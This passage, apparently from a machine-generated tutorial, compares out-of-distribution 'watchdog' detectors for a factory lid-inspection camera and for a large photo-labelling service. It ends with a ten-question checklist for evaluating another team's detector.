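Suppose a camera above a conveyor belt photographs one metal lid a second under a fixed lamp. A supplier's classifier labels each lid "good", "scratched" or "dented" and returns nothing else. The factory has plenty of pictures of ordinary lids but no examples of the problems it needs to detect, such as a lid from another product, a glove on the belt or a camera knocked out of position.

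A watchdog suits this case. An eight-hour shift produces 28,800 pictures, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% means about 29 false alarms, few enough for an inspector to check. Even a 13-millisecond pass fits easily within the second between lids. Since the pictures are so alike, the engineer should try PCA first and use an autoencoder only if it catches more of a few unfamiliar objects placed in view as a test.

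The factory still needs other checks alongside the watchdog. If the lamp fails, the picture will be dark and plain, and the autoencoder may reconstruct it very well, so the system should also check average brightness. A hairline crack may change too few pixels to raise the reconstruction error. If the classifier labels an ordinary scratched lid "good", the watchdog won't flag it, so the factory still has to inspect a sample of accepted lids by hand.

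Suppose a photo service labels a million uploads a day with a classifier that has 1,000 classes. If the classifier is as accurate as the large model in the two-supervisor study, it gives about 148,000 wrong labels a day even if every photo belongs to a familiar class. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would catch none of these errors. Any new classes, such as an unlisted breed of dog, will look much like the old ones.

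The service should start with the classifier's top probability, which takes almost no extra computation, and add a feature distance for images that the classifier labels too confidently. It could send doubtful photographs to a larger model instead of rejecting them. An autoencoder trained on such varied uploads would probably reconstruct nearly any image accurately.

Small changes in either setting could reverse the choice. A factory that introduced a new product every week would have to keep retraining its watchdog. A photo service that accepted only passport pictures from its own booths would receive images almost as uniform as those from the conveyor belt.

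### Questions to ask about someone else's watchdog

1. Did the test measure the detection of unfamiliar inputs or of wrong labels?
2. Do the unfamiliar images resemble what the system will receive? Look for classes left out of training, with a separate result for each kind.
3. Did the developers try images simpler than the familiar ones, such as blank, dark or blurred pictures?
4. How did the top probability, a feature distance and plain image brightness do on the same test?
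5. Did any unfamiliar images influence the bottleneck width, the threshold or the decision to stop training, and if so, did the final test use other kinds?
6. What are the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold on offer, and how many alarms a day would that mean?
7. How many times did the developers train the network, how much did the results vary, and did they test the exact copy that you will run?
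8. Does the score stay level when nothing is wrong? One detector in *OOD-RL-Bench* had scores that rose during every normal flight, and it "detected" a nonexistent fault with an AUROC of 0.812.
9. Does the documentation give the error formula, the pixel range and the image size? Without them, a threshold of 5 means nothing.
10. On what hardware did the developers measure speed and memory, and was the classifier running at the same time?
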